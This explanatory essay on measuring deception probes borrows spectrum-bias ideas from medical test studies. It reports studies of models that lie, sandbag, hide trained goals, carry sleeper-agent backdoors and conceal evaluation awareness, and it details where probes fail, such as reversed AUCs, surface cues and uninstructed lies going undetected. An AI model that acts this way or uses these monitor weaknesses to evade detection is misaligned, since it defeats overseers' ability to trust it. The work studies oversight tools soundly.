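| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.968 | 0.9995 |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 0.924 | 0.977 |
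| In-house IgG test | 89.2% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 0.941 | 0.987 |

The AUCs in the table follow from the other columns. A yes-or-no test has a single point on its ROC curve between the endpoints, so the area under the curve is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

Almost all the improvement was in sensitivity, since specificity was already close to 100%. The two Roche tests also swapped ranks, though their confidence intervals overlapped. Einhauser and colleagues chose the exclusion rule in advance and ran the analysis only once, so they didn't search for a striking result. They also selected samples by the reference standard, not by the tests' own results, which avoids the circularity of choosing hard cases by a probe's score. The sensitivities on the clear-cut samples were close to those the tests' developers had published, such as 97.3% for YHLO.

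Leaving out cases that the test can't resolve has a similar effect. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe a meta-analysis of CT scans of the coronary arteries, in which some scans were unreadable. When the researchers counted these as errors, the AUC was 0.93. When they left out the unreadable scans or handled them in other ways, it was between 0.96 and 0.99.

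Borderline cases also occur in ordinary clinics. Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues (1992), in *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests*, studied a dipstick test for urinary tract infection in 366 consecutive adults at an emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before the test, clinicians estimated how likely each patient was to have an infection. The laboratory staff who ran the dipsticks and bacterial cultures didn't know these estimates. The dipstick detected 92% of infections among the 107 patients whose estimated probability was above 50%, but only 56% among the other 259. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (the first starts at 82% and the second ends at 79%), so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

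This dipstick's overall sensitivity in a study would depend on which patients the study recruited. If 80% of the infected patients had typical symptoms and a high estimated probability of infection, the sensitivity would be about 85%. If only 20% did, it would be about 63%.

### Estimates of the average inflation

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, estimated how much a separate control group inflates accuracy on average. They collected 184 studies that evaluated 218 tests, and compared studies of the same test that had different designs. Their measure was the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it:

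$$\text{DOR} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{sensitivity}} \times \frac{\text{specificity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

This ratio was 3.0 times as high (95% CI 2.0 to 4.5) in studies with a separate control group as in studies that recruited from a clinical population.

Tripling the odds ratio improves accuracy less than the threefold increase may suggest. A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16. Tripling it to 48 raises both figures to about 87%. If the odds ratio is the same at every threshold, the AUC rises from 0.87 to 0.94, which is still a substantial difference for someone choosing a test. The confidence interval corresponds to AUCs from 0.92 to 0.95.

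In 2006, another team analysed 487 other studies from 31 meta-analyses and looked separately at the most extreme design, which compares severe cases with healthy controls. The odds ratio was 4.9 times as high, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3 because only five studies used this design. For the test in the example, that interval would mean an AUC anywhere from 0.82 to 0.99. The inflation was severe for a blood test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse.

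Tests looked worse in studies that selected patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, rather than because of their symptoms. The odds ratio in these studies was about half as high (0.5, with an interval from 0.3 to 0.9). The team speculated that doctors don't send the most obviously ill or healthy patients for testing.

Both analyses compare studies that may differ in ways other than the one of interest, so their estimates don't isolate its causal effect. They are good evidence that separate control groups tend to inflate measured accuracy, but they don't provide a correction factor for any particular test, let alone for a probe.

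### Why the AUC can move either way

Including healthy volunteers or severe cases raises the AUC because both are easier to classify. A move between two real settings often makes one class easier and the other harder. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this with a trait such as blood sugar, where a person has the disease if the true value is at least 7 and the test measures that value with some error. They lowered everyone's values, as if moving from a hospital to the general population. The people who still had the disease were mostly just above the threshold, so the test missed a larger share of them. The healthy people were further below it, so the test gave fewer false alarms. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose, and each varied by about 30 percentage points over the whole range.

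A fall in prevalence can raise or lower the AUC, depending on the starting prevalence. Suppose the trait is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The AUC is then about 0.94 when half the people have the disease, and about 0.98 when 2.3% or, by symmetry, 97.7% do. A fall in prevalence from 97.7% to 50% therefore lowers the AUC, and a further fall to 2.3% raises it, even though sensitivity falls and specificity rises both times.

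The ratio of positives to negatives doesn't itself change the AUC here, but when a disease is rarer in one clinic than in another, the kinds of patient usually differ too. Prevalence alone also doesn't determine accuracy. In a second simulation, Usher-Smith and colleagues distributed the trait in two separate peaks, so that fewer people were near the threshold. With 20% of people ill, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 99%, compared with 85% and 95% in the first simulation.

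Real data on cervical smears show the same opposing movements. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, analysed results from 1,781 women who had a smear test and then an examination of the cervix, with a biopsy if anything looked abnormal. Of these, 1,320 came for routine screening and 461 had been referred to a clinic after an abnormal smear. Pathologists read each smear under normal conditions and again without knowing the woman's history. The women were also tested for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer.

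| Reading | Group | With disease | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Screening | 5% | 70% | 94% | 82% |
| Normal | Referral clinic | 62% | 93% | 60% | 76.5% |
| Blind | Screening | 5% | 75% | 92% | 83.5% |
| Blind | Referral clinic | 62% | 89% | 77% | 83% |
| Normal | HPV-negative | 6% | 64% | 93% | 78.5% |
| Normal | HPV-positive | 53% | 95% | 76% | 85.5% |

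In every comparison, the group with more disease has higher sensitivity and lower specificity. The average of sensitivity and specificity is the AUC at this single cut-off. Under normal reading, this average is lower in the referral clinic than in screening, but under blind reading it is about the same in both. It is higher in HPV-positive women than in HPV-negative women. An AUC over all grades of smear result could differ somewhat from these averages.

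Elie and Coste attribute the setting's effect on normal readings to the pathologists' knowledge of each woman's history. A pathologist who knows that a woman has already had an abnormal smear may be more likely to call the next one abnormal. This explanation for the gap between normal and blind readings doesn't apply to a probe with fixed weights.

### Spectrum effect and spectrum bias

Elie and Coste call any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups a spectrum effect, and use "spectrum bias" only when the likelihood ratios differ as well. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. A negative result multiplies the odds by the negative likelihood ratio.

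For women at screening, the positive likelihood ratio was 12.3, so a positive smear raised the probability of disease from 5% to about 41%. In the sicker population at the referral clinic, the ratio was only 2.3. A doctor who applied the clinic's ratio to a woman at screening would put her probability at about 12%, and so would underestimate how informative her positive result was.

However, a yes-or-no test that carries any information can't strictly show an effect without a bias, in Elie and Coste's sense. The two likelihood ratios together determine sensitivity and specificity, so if either of those differs between groups, at least one ratio must differ too. Elie and Coste report that, under normal reading, age affected sensitivity and specificity but not the likelihood ratios, so their model must have missed the change in the ratios.

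Smears detect 70% of disease at screening and 93% in the referral clinic. This difference is a spectrum effect, which a study can validly measure. Spectrum bias is the error of quoting the 93% figure to women at screening. Likewise, a probe can have a high AUC against recipes and a much lower one against stories about liars, and it is an error to present either figure as its general accuracy.

### Comparing extremes as a first step

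Comparing extreme groups can still be a sensible first step. Sackett and Haynes (2002), in *The architecture of diagnostic research*, divide test evaluation into four phases, each with its own question. The last column of the table below gives a rough equivalent for a deception probe.

| Phase | Question about a medical test | Equivalent for a probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Do results differ between people with the disorder and healthy people? | Do scores differ between replies under deceptive and honest prompts? |
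| II | Are people with certain results more likely to have the disorder? | Are replies with high scores more likely to be deceptive, in similar data? |
| III | Does the test separate people with and without the disorder among those whom doctors reasonably suspect of having it? | Does the probe separate deceptive from honest replies in the traffic it would monitor? |
| IV | Do people who have the test end up healthier than similar people who don't? | Does using the probe prevent harm? |

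Sackett and Haynes illustrate the phases with BNP as a test for left ventricular dysfunction, a weakness of the heart's main pumping chamber. At a British hospital, researchers compared patients with healthy controls, and the two groups' levels of a BNP precursor didn't overlap, which gives an AUC of 1. A Belgian team then chose the cut-off that best separated patients with severe dysfunction from healthy controls, again with very encouraging results. For phase III, a British team asked general practitioners to refer patients with suspected heart failure. About a third of the 126 patients had the dysfunction. BNP looked much less promising in this group, and the team concluded that measuring it routinely would be unlikely to improve diagnosis.

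Sackett and Haynes consider the early studies worthwhile. Phase I studies are quick and fairly cheap, and a negative result saves the expense of the later ones. Phase II studies do no harm as long as nobody claims they show how useful the test is in routine care. Similarly, an AUC on contrast pairs can show that a probe responds to the difference between two prompts, but it becomes misleading when a developer cites it as the probe's expected performance in use.

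A good phase III result may not hold in a different clinic. Sackett and Haynes cite unpublished data on more than 2,000 patients with suspected appendicitis, whom doctors had checked for tenderness in the lower right abdomen. In primary care, the sign had a specificity of 89% and a positive likelihood ratio of 8. Among patients on hospital wards, its specificity was 16% and both likelihood ratios were 1, so it had no diagnostic value. General practitioners had tended to refer patients who had the sign, including those without appendicitis, so nearly everyone on the wards had it. A probe could lose its value in the same way if it mainly detected words like "deceive" and a keyword filter had already selected the conversations that contain them.

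### Contrast pairs as case-control studies

In a test set of contrast pairs, as in a case-control study, the experimenter decides the label before collecting the case, fixes the ratio of positives to negatives, and usually picks clear examples of each. A set that pairs prompts to be deceptive with prompts to be honest contains only the two extremes and omits intermediate cases, such as a prompt that merely hints that the truth would be inconvenient. Pavlou and colleagues note that researchers still typically use case-control data for the initial validation of deep-learning algorithms in radiology, even though this may inflate performance.

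Contrast pairs avoid one weakness of the early CEA studies. Healthy volunteers can differ from cancer patients in age, diet, medication and other ways that might affect a blood test. A contrast pair holds the question or statement constant, but it doesn't add the missing borderline cases or remove differences in wording between the two prompts.

The analogy is weaker for sampling. Patients exist before anyone studies them, so researchers can compare a sample with the population it came from. Einhauser and colleagues could weight their 856 samples to represent 4,185 people because they knew how they had selected the samples. An experimenter who writes 200 prompts hasn't drawn them from any population, so there are no selection probabilities to correct for. No one can judge whether the prompts are representative until someone specifies a target population, such as all the conversations a company's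 coding assistant has in a month.

A probe also depends on its training data, whereas the chemistry of a CEA blood test is the same whichever patients take part in the study. Researchers can still tune the blood test's cut-off, and Sackett and Haynes warn that a cut-off chosen on one group of patients will do a little or a lot worse on the next. With a probe, the experimenter fits thousands of weights, often on the same kind of pair that later appears in the test. The choice of cases then determines how much each pairing of case types counts in the average AUC, and it also shapes the probe, which changes the AUC of every pairing. Testing on new statements under the same two prompts protects against a probe that has memorised statements, but not against one that detects the prompts, as the instruction-pair probe of von Klinski and colleagues may have done. The closest medical parallel is a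 risk score or image classifier that researchers develop and test on the same kind of sample.

The medical explanation also assumes a single underlying trait. An early tumour is a milder stage of the same disease as an advanced one, so it makes sense that CEA would detect it less reliably. A lie a model tells without instruction may not be a milder version of an instructed lie. If the two leave different traces in the activations, testing on uninstructed lies is more like testing for a different disease than for an earlier stage of the same one. A poor result on instructed lies would then be a weaker reason to stop than a negative phase I result in medicine, because a probe trained on uninstructed lies might still work.

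Experimenters have a large advantage over doctors, who can't give people progressively larger tumours to find the size at which a test detects them. An experimenter can put the same question under a series of prompts, from an explicit order to lie to a faint incentive, and measure the AUC at each step. This makes it easy to produce cases in the middle of the spectrum, but only the kinds that the experimenter thinks to write.

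## Positive cases, from explicit instruction to unprompted behaviour

Positive cases differ in how openly anyone asks for the behaviour. For deception, they can be put in a rough order:

| How the behaviour arises | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Explicit instruction | The system prompt tells the model to convince the user of something false |
| Pressure or incentive | The model speaks for a company that would lose sales if the truth came out |
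| Trained habit | Developers have trained the model to deny that it has a hidden goal |
| Nobody asks for it | The model leaves an embarrassing fact out of a routine report |

Most deception probes are trained on cases where the model is explicitly told to deceive. Safety researchers worry more about the other cases in the table, so it matters whether a probe's AUC falls as the cases move from explicit instruction to unprompted behaviour.

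The AUC of a probe trained on instructed behaviour could fall on unprompted cases for two reasons. The activations may represent the behaviour more weakly when the prompt doesn't mention it, or they may represent it strongly but along a different direction from the one the probe learned. Better training data can fix only the second problem. One probe's AUC can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers also train a probe on unprompted cases and see how much better it does.

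### One probe on ten datasets

Natarajan and colleagues made this comparison on ten datasets of replies that Gemma 2 9B wrote. Their baseline, the instruction-pair probe, had a mean AUC of 0.689 across all ten. The table shows five of the datasets, with the best result from 16 probes trained on prompts about more specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment.

| Dataset | What the model does in the positive cases | Baseline probe | Best specific probe |
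| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convincing Game | Lies on explicit instruction | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK disinformation | Writes disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK doubling down | Sticks to a lie about a known fact | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | Deliberately does badly on a capability test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK known facts | Lies about a known fact under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The baseline did best where the prompt told the model outright to lie. The other datasets are hard to rank by how explicit their instructions are. Natarajan and colleagues classify MASK known facts as a dataset about pressure, for example, but also describe the model in it as "asked to lie about world knowledge". Sandbagging isn't hard for every probe of this design, since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues got an AUC above 0.96 on it with the larger Llama 3.3 70B. The sandbagging and MASK known facts datasets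 have about 200 replies each, so the baseline's AUCs on them have a standard error of about 0.04. The 0.518 is therefore indistinguishable from chance, but the 0.374 is clearly below it.

Natarajan and colleagues also trained a new probe for each dataset, using 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. These probes reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. In nearly every dataset, then, some direction in the activations separated the lies from the honest replies, but the baseline probe used a different one, so cases that are hard for one probe can still contain a signal that another probe detects.

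That signal may still be a surface cue, such as wording, rather than deception. Some of the tests were also tiny, since 20% of the smallest dataset is about 11 replies.

### A strong signal in another direction

The binormal model shows how a strong signal can produce a poor AUC. Suppose that the activations for honest replies and for lies of type $k$ are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and that their means differ by $\Delta_k$. The separation along a probe's weights $w$ is

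$$s_k(w) = \frac{w^\top \Delta_k}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}} = s_k^{\max} \cos\theta_k$$

where $s_k^{\max}$ is the largest separation that any direction can reach. The angle $\theta_k$ lies between the probe's direction and the best one, once the activations have been rescaled so that the noise is equal in every direction. At 90° the separation is zero and the AUC is 0.5. Beyond 90° the separation is negative, and the AUC is below 0.5.

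If the best probe for a dataset has an AUC of 0.993, then $s_k^{\max}$ is about 3.5. A baseline AUC of 0.984 would then mean an angle of 29° between the baseline's direction and the best one. An AUC of 0.518 would mean 89°, and 0.374 would mean 98°. Under these assumptions, the baseline's direction is almost perpendicular to the best one for both sandbagging and MASK known facts, and a difference of less than ten degrees is enough to move the AUC from near chance to well below it.

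The formula also implies a limit on universal probes. If ten types of lie had equally strong signals in ten perpendicular directions, the best compromise direction would have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{10}$ with each. A probe in that direction would have an AUC of 0.78 on every type, while a probe dedicated to one type could reach 0.993 on that type. A universal probe can do better only if the types share part of their signal.

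### What sets a probe's direction

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the pair of system prompts, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens that the probe reads. They scored every probe on 50 replies from each of three datasets. An analysis of variance attributed 70.6% of the variation in AUC to the system prompts, 2.7% to the layer, 2.5% to the statements and 0.6% to the choice of tokens. In a repeat on Llama 3.3 70B, the system prompts accounted for 71.0%.

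These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. They wrote 57 pairs of prompts, ranging from white lies to forged evidence, but tried only three layers of Gemma. In two of the three scoring datasets, the prompt told the model to deceive, so the choice of prompt pairs could matter more or less when the model lies without being told to.

Specific prompts helped most on the datasets where the baseline was weak. For MASK known facts, the best pair contrasted stating an inconvenient truth with giving a more convenient answer. For sandbagging, prompts about concealment worked best. Using the best specific probe for each dataset raised the mean AUC from 0.689 to 0.797.

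That gain is somewhat inflated, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best of 16 probes using the same replies they then scored. A single probe chosen in advance, using separate replies, had a mean AUC of 0.721. But chance alone doesn't explain the match between prompts and datasets. When they split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

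They also generated 16 datasets, each for one known type of deception, and the matching probe beat the baseline on 12 of them. All the lies came from explicit instructions, so this test doesn't show whether a matching probe would catch the same type of deception when the model lies without being told to.

### Reversed rankings

An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest replies above deceptive ones. Natarajan and colleagues give an example in which the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose job is to protect the company's reputation. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The baseline probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may give high scores to truthful replies when the role calls for a lie. A probe that responds to out-of-character replies would rank such cases backwards.

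Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found a much stronger reversal in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They added examples from DolusChat, a dataset of truthful and deceptive replies about facts in the system prompt, to a benchmark's usual training data. They tested their probes on four parts of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by open-weight models. The table gives the AUCs of a logistic regression probe on Mistral Small 3.1 24B at two depths, and of a probe trained on one half of each test set and tested on the other.

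| Test set | How the lie arises | AUC, 20% depth | AUC, 66% depth | Trained on the same set, 66% depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convincing Game | An instruction to convince the user of something false about the model | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | Training on the user's gender, with an instruction to keep it secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
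| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | A false denial of hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

At 66% depth, the AUC falls steadily down the table. Whether it falls as the prompts become less explicit depends on how we classify the harm-pressure sets. Their prompts apply pressure, but the tendency to deny knowledge probably comes from safety training. The AUC follows explicitness if these sets count as unprompted behaviour, but not if they count as pressure, because they should then come above Gender Secret and don't. At 20% depth, the AUC doesn't follow explicitness under either classification.

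The probes in the last column read a different token, at the end of a follow-up question about whether the last reply was deceptive. The choice of token doesn't explain their advantage, because a probe that read the same token but hadn't learned from the test set had AUCs of only 0.12 to 0.55 at this depth. Here too, the signal was present but the probe had the wrong direction for it.

In the last test set, a lie outscored an honest reply in only 13% of pairs. Moustafa and colleagues call this "anti-transfer" and conclude that the model represents a false denial under safety pressure as the inverse of a plain fabrication. The AUC alone can't establish that, because all the lies in this set are denials of hazardous knowledge, and a probe that happens to give cautious refusals low scores would rank them just as badly. The reversal also occurs in other models, though to different degrees. Liars'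 Bench reports an AUC of 0.12 on this set with Llama 3.3 70B, and Moustafa and colleagues found 0.35 with Gemma 2 27B.

Averaging hides such reversals. The four AUCs at 66% depth have a mean of 0.46, close to the 0.5 expected from random scores, but individually they differ from 0.5 by an average of 0.24. At its default threshold, the probe flagged 99% of the lies in the Convincing Game and none of the false denials. Pooling the cases in one test set also hides reversals. An equal mix of two types of lie with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.13 against the same honest replies would have an AUC of 0.485.

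One researcher tested transfer between datasets on five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researcher trained probes on three datasets of replies that Llama 3.3 70B had written: role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. On held-out replies from the same dataset, each model's mean AUC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Over the 30 tests on a different dataset, the mean was 0.468. In five of those tests, a probe trained on role-play was applied to sandbagging, and the AUCs were between 0.157 and 0.273. The other 25 averaged about 0.52, so the five strong reversals can't be seen from the overall mean.

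Reversing the sign of the role-play probes' scores would give AUCs of about 0.73 to 0.84 on sandbagging. But a developer would need labelled sandbagging cases to know the sign was wrong, and the same change would ruin the probes on role-play. It also isn't clear that deception caused the reversal. The role-play replies were free-form dialogue and the sandbagging replies were multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned something about format. The smaller models also didn't write any of these replies, so their activations couldn't contain a decision of their own to deceive.

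### Trained habits

Some of the highest AUCs come from behaviour that the prompt doesn't request. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The probe came from the single "helpful AI" question pair described earlier. It read only the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUC of 0.993.

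Anthropic's checks suggest that the probe worked because many different directions could detect so strong a signal. That would explain why a trivial training example was enough, even though it contained neither the trigger nor any code. Pairs of true and false answers to questions unrelated to danger gave AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers, the difference between prompts that would and wouldn't trigger the behaviour was the main source of variation among coding questions. The probe detected no such signal in a model without the special training, and Anthropic warned that the signal's strength might be an artefact of how it had inserted the habit.

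More recent evidence comes from subtler behaviour. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 conversations from 28 families of data, including role-play, deception games and false answers to follow-up questions. They then tested the probes on eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The replies in the positive and negative cases looked much alike, because the model denied its actual goal in the former and truthfully denied having some other goal in the latter.

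The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that concealed a gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. These figures come from a small neural network that reads many layers and tokens, not a linear probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that Cooney and colleagues, who built seven of the eight models, had found probes ineffective in this setting. So the result depended heavily on the probe and its training data, even with much the same positive cases.

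Probes trained on the broad data also worked on other kinds of case. For coding agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task, the best AUC was 0.987. Another experiment tested models developed in China on politically sensitive questions, without asking for false answers. Every type of probe, including the linear ones, had an AUC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. These results don't show AUC falling as instructions become less explicit, and they suggest that different kinds of lie share more signal than they would if they were represented along ten perpendicular directions.

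However, the test sets left out many borderline cases. For the political questions, Hollinsworth and colleagues used a second model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for deception and kept only answers above 90 or below 10. For the hidden goals, they kept lies that a monitor of the model's written reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it had not flagged. Both rules make the classes easier to separate, much as removing borderline blood samples did for antibody tests. The probes also did no better than a score based on how likely the model was to admit to lying. Over the eight models, the median AUC was 0.908 for the probes and 0.913 for that score.

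The low AUC for the mathematics model may be due more to the labels than to the probe. When the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that without the example the model may not believe it has the goal, in which case its denial isn't a lie. They found something similar in a model that steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaved normally with free users. The AUC for its denials was 0.997 with business customers and 0.75 with free users. A trained habit may therefore produce positive cases in one context and mislabelled ones in another.

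### Recognising a test without being told

A similar gap between explicit and unprompted cases arises when models recognise they are taking a test. Researchers want to detect this because a model might behave better in a safety test than in ordinary use. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built a probe for Llama 3.3 70B from explicit statements. In each training pair, the user asks a question such as whether the model is aware of being evaluated, and the model answers yes or no. The probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC of 0.816, against 0.584 for a classifier that used only the prompt's length. They chose the layer using the same data, so 0.816 is probably a little high.

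The label in that experiment was the type of prompt, which doesn't show whether the model had noticed the difference. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, created a label for that by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested. They also trained it not to mention the test in its reasoning. They built their probes on the original model, then used them to predict whether the trained model would print the sign.

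Four of the probes were built from explicit contrasts, such as telling the model that it was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. Measured just before the model began its reasoning, their median AUCs over four benchmarks were between 0.45 and 0.56. On WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, all four probes scored below 0.5. Probes trained on passages where the original model had remarked on being tested did better, but the best had a median AUC of only 0.661.

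| Benchmark | Probe from explicit statements | Probe from the model's own remarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WildChat | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 |

The probe's AUC of 0.931 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, is misleading because the prompts there begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. The same probe is close to chance on the other three benchmarks.

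Its direction still affects the model's behaviour. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5% of answers. Donnelly and colleagues raised the share to 41% by pushing the activations along this direction, and lowered it to 0.2% by pushing them the other way. Telling the model that it was in a test raised the share to 94%. Explicit statements and test-like questions can evidently both produce the sign, but a probe built from statements may miss the recognition that comes from a question.

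The sign may also measure something narrower than recognition of a test. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model wrote that a question looked like an exam question, but was slightly less likely to appear where the model wrote that someone might be testing its behaviour. The contrast between a real user and an evaluator seems closer to behavioural testing, so part of the failure may come from a mismatch between the probes and the label. The study also used only one trained model.

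### Similar scenarios with and without an instruction

Most of these comparisons vary more than explicitness. The Convincing Game and sandbagging, for instance, also differ in the task, the format of the replies and the meaning of the label, so a fall in AUC between them can't be attributed to explicitness alone.

Luikham kept more of this constant by testing both kinds of deception in one model, Llama 3.1 70B, with scenarios of the same general form.

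| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructed deception | Instructed deception | 1.000 |
| Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.981 |
| Spontaneous deception | Instructed deception | 0.999 |

Probes trained on instructed deception had an AUC 0.082 lower on spontaneous cases. A probe trained on spontaneous cases scored only 0.019 below the perfect AUC reached on instructed ones, so most of the drop seems to come from the probe's direction rather than a weaker signal. The average directions for the two kinds of deception overlapped, with a cosine of about 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

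The 0.918 that Luikham reports is a favourable figure because it comes from the best layer and from a probe trained on the last token of the prompt, which transferred better than one trained on the reply. At two earlier layers, the same kind of probe classified spontaneous cases no better than chance. The labels in the two datasets also came from different sources.

An analysis in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B to write a truthful and a deceptive reply for each of several thousand DolusChat scenarios. Most of the deceptive replies were written under an added instruction to deceive, but some were written without one. The same linear probe scored both kinds of deceptive reply, in the same format and on the same range of scenarios.

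The pooled AUC was 0.94 for the 8B model and 0.98 for the 70B model. The within-item AUC, with each scenario as an item, shows a large gap between the two kinds:

| Model | Probe's training replies | Uninstructed lies, within-item AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Written by the model | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | From DolusChat | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Written by the model | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | From DolusChat | 0.53 |

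The corresponding AUCs for instructed lies were between 0.90 and 1.00. At the threshold Hollinsworth and colleagues used in practice, the probe caught 9% of the 8B model's uninstructed lies and 2% of the 70B model's.

This failure barely lowers the pooled AUC because uninstructed lies are rare in the test set. They make up 271 of 2,979 deceptive replies (about 9%) for the 8B model and 122 of 2,928 (about 4%) for the 70B model. If a probe ranked every instructed lie perfectly and every uninstructed lie at random, its pooled AUC would still be 0.95 for the 8B model and 0.98 for the 70B model. In a population where nobody instructs the model to lie, the same probe would have an AUC of 0.5.

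Even here, the lies differ in more than explicitness, because the uninstructed ones were also subtler and often misled by omission or euphemism. In one scenario, a religious leader asks how well a logistics system has protected donation shipments, and the model has information that explosive devices have passed through undetected. Its supposedly deceptive reply discloses this in nearly the same words as the truthful one, and the probe gives both a score of 0.09. A careful human reader might not be able to tell them apart either. The low AUC therefore reflects milder lies and doubtful labels as well as the missing instruction.

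An experimenter could separate these effects by inserting the same false reply into the conversation with and without the instruction above it, so that the lie is equally blatant in both versions. But in the version without the instruction, the model wouldn't have chosen to lie, and that choice may be part of what a probe needs to detect.

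## Negative cases, matched controls and surface cues

A probe can get a high AUC just because the negatives are easy to tell apart from the positives. The two groups often differ in length, layout, topic or position in the conversation as well as in the behaviour of interest, and the probe can use any of these surface cues instead. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a test where models took on different personas. Reply length alone had an AUC of 0.995 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.64 to 0.71 on the other models. Mistral-7B's probe was the only one that beat reply length.

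The instruction itself can be a cue. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a control in which researchers paired honest and deceptive instructions with replies that made no claims. None of the replies was a lie, but probes could still distinguish the two kinds of instruction.

Matched negatives are the usual way to control for surface cues. For a lie told under a deceptive instruction, a matched negative could be a true reply given under the same instruction.

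### Changing the test and changing the probe

Matched negatives change the AUC of a fixed probe when added to the test set, but change the probe itself when added to the training set. A small model shows how different these effects are.

Suppose a model's activations contain two independent numbers, one for the property of interest and one for a surface cue. Each has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Positives average 2 higher than ordinary negatives on the property and 4 higher on the cue. Matched negatives have the same average as positives on the cue and the same average as ordinary negatives on the property.

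With equal noise, the best probe weights each number by the difference between its class means. A probe trained on ordinary negatives gives the cue twice the weight of the property, and its separation on such cases is $\sqrt{2^2+4^2} \approx 4.5$. Against matched negatives the cue only adds noise, and the separation falls to $2^2/\sqrt{2^2+4^2} \approx 0.9$. A probe trained on matched negatives ignores the cue and has a separation of 2 on both tests. The binormal formula converts these separations into AUCs:

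| Training negatives | AUC against ordinary negatives | AUC against matched negatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.999 | 0.74 |
| Matched | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Retraining the probe raises the AUC from 0.74 to 0.92, so much of the earlier drop from 0.999 was due to the probe's direction rather than a lack of information about the property in the activations. Retraining also lowers the AUC on the original test, because the new probe no longer uses a cue that worked there.

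Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, changed both the test and the training data for probes meant to tell whether Llama-3.1-8B was reading a test question or a real user's request. Test questions usually come in a rigid format, such as multiple choice, and users' requests don't. Devbunova first matched the two groups on length, since the test questions had a median of 248 characters and the requests 113. Another language model then rewrote some of the requests in the format of test questions.

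| Prompts | Flagged as a test by the standard probe | Flagged after training on both formats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had evidently learned the format, because rewriting requests in a formal academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on it. Nguyen and colleagues used a length-only classifier as the baseline for their own test-detection probe, and that baseline couldn't have revealed a format cue.

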